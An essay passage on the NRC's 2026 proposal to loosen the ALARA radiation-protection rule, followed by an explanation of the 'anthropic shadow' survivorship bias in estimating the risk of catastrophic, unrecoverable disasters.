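In *NRC Proposes Modernization of Radiation Protection Rules, Reaffirms Current Safety Standards* (2026), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission argues that keeping ALARA can add costs "without a measurable safety benefit." But at such low doses, nobody could measure the benefit even if it were real. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, objects that the agency is allowing higher doses to save the industry money even though it has reaffirmed that no dose is safe (The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026)).

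The reasons for urgency came largely from outside radiation science. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework* mentions a national energy emergency and global competition in technologies such as AI, which needs a lot of electricity. It estimates that the new rule would save the industry about $9.5 million a year. That is little for an industry with more than 90 reactors, and hard to reconcile with the complaint that ALARA has been a crushing burden. But the estimate leaves out some benefits that the agency could not quantify, and Nieh expects designers of new, smaller reactors to gain more than owners of existing ones.

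McDermott (2026) reports in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* that the Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA. Public comments on the NRC's radiation proposal closed on 31 August 2026, and the change could take effect early in 2027. The NRC has also been completing other rules under the same presidential order, including one on licensing hearings that it published on 3 November (National Law Review, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026). If the radiation proposal is adopted, the government will have loosened one of the best-known examples of a regulatory ratchet while still accepting the scientific model behind it.

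### Disasters that leave nobody to learn

All these collections contain only harms that somebody survived and recorded. Even the Czech data may have this gap, since the historical registers could omit a hamlet that a medieval flood permanently destroyed. The gap matters much more for a disaster that could end a whole society.

Suppose that a disaster has a probability P of happening in some period, and that people have a probability Q of surviving it. Among the possible histories in which somebody is left to look back, the share that include the disaster is

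PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

If P is 50% and Q is 10%, this share is only about 9%. Survivors who estimated the danger from their own past would usually find no disaster there, although the true chance of one was 50%. If nobody can survive the disaster, no surviving society has one in its past, however great the danger was. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described this bias in 2010 and called it the anthropic shadow.

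Philosophers disagree about how far people should correct for survivorship bias. Survival is more likely in a world where the danger is small, so people may be entitled to treat their own survival as some evidence of safety. Either way, NASA learned from the loss of Challenger to abandon its old booster joint, but no one can learn from an unrecoverable disaster to close off the option that caused it.

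Anyone who wants to close such an option in time has to rely on theory, small experiments or lesser accidents. Lesser accidents may reassure people, as the near-miss experiments showed. Theory can leave out a process nobody has thought of, as the forecasts of ozone loss did. Governments could correct those forecasts because the hole appeared while most of the ozone layer was still there. We can learn little from a long record of similar recoveries about what people would do if the first clear evidence of a danger came too late for them to act on it.
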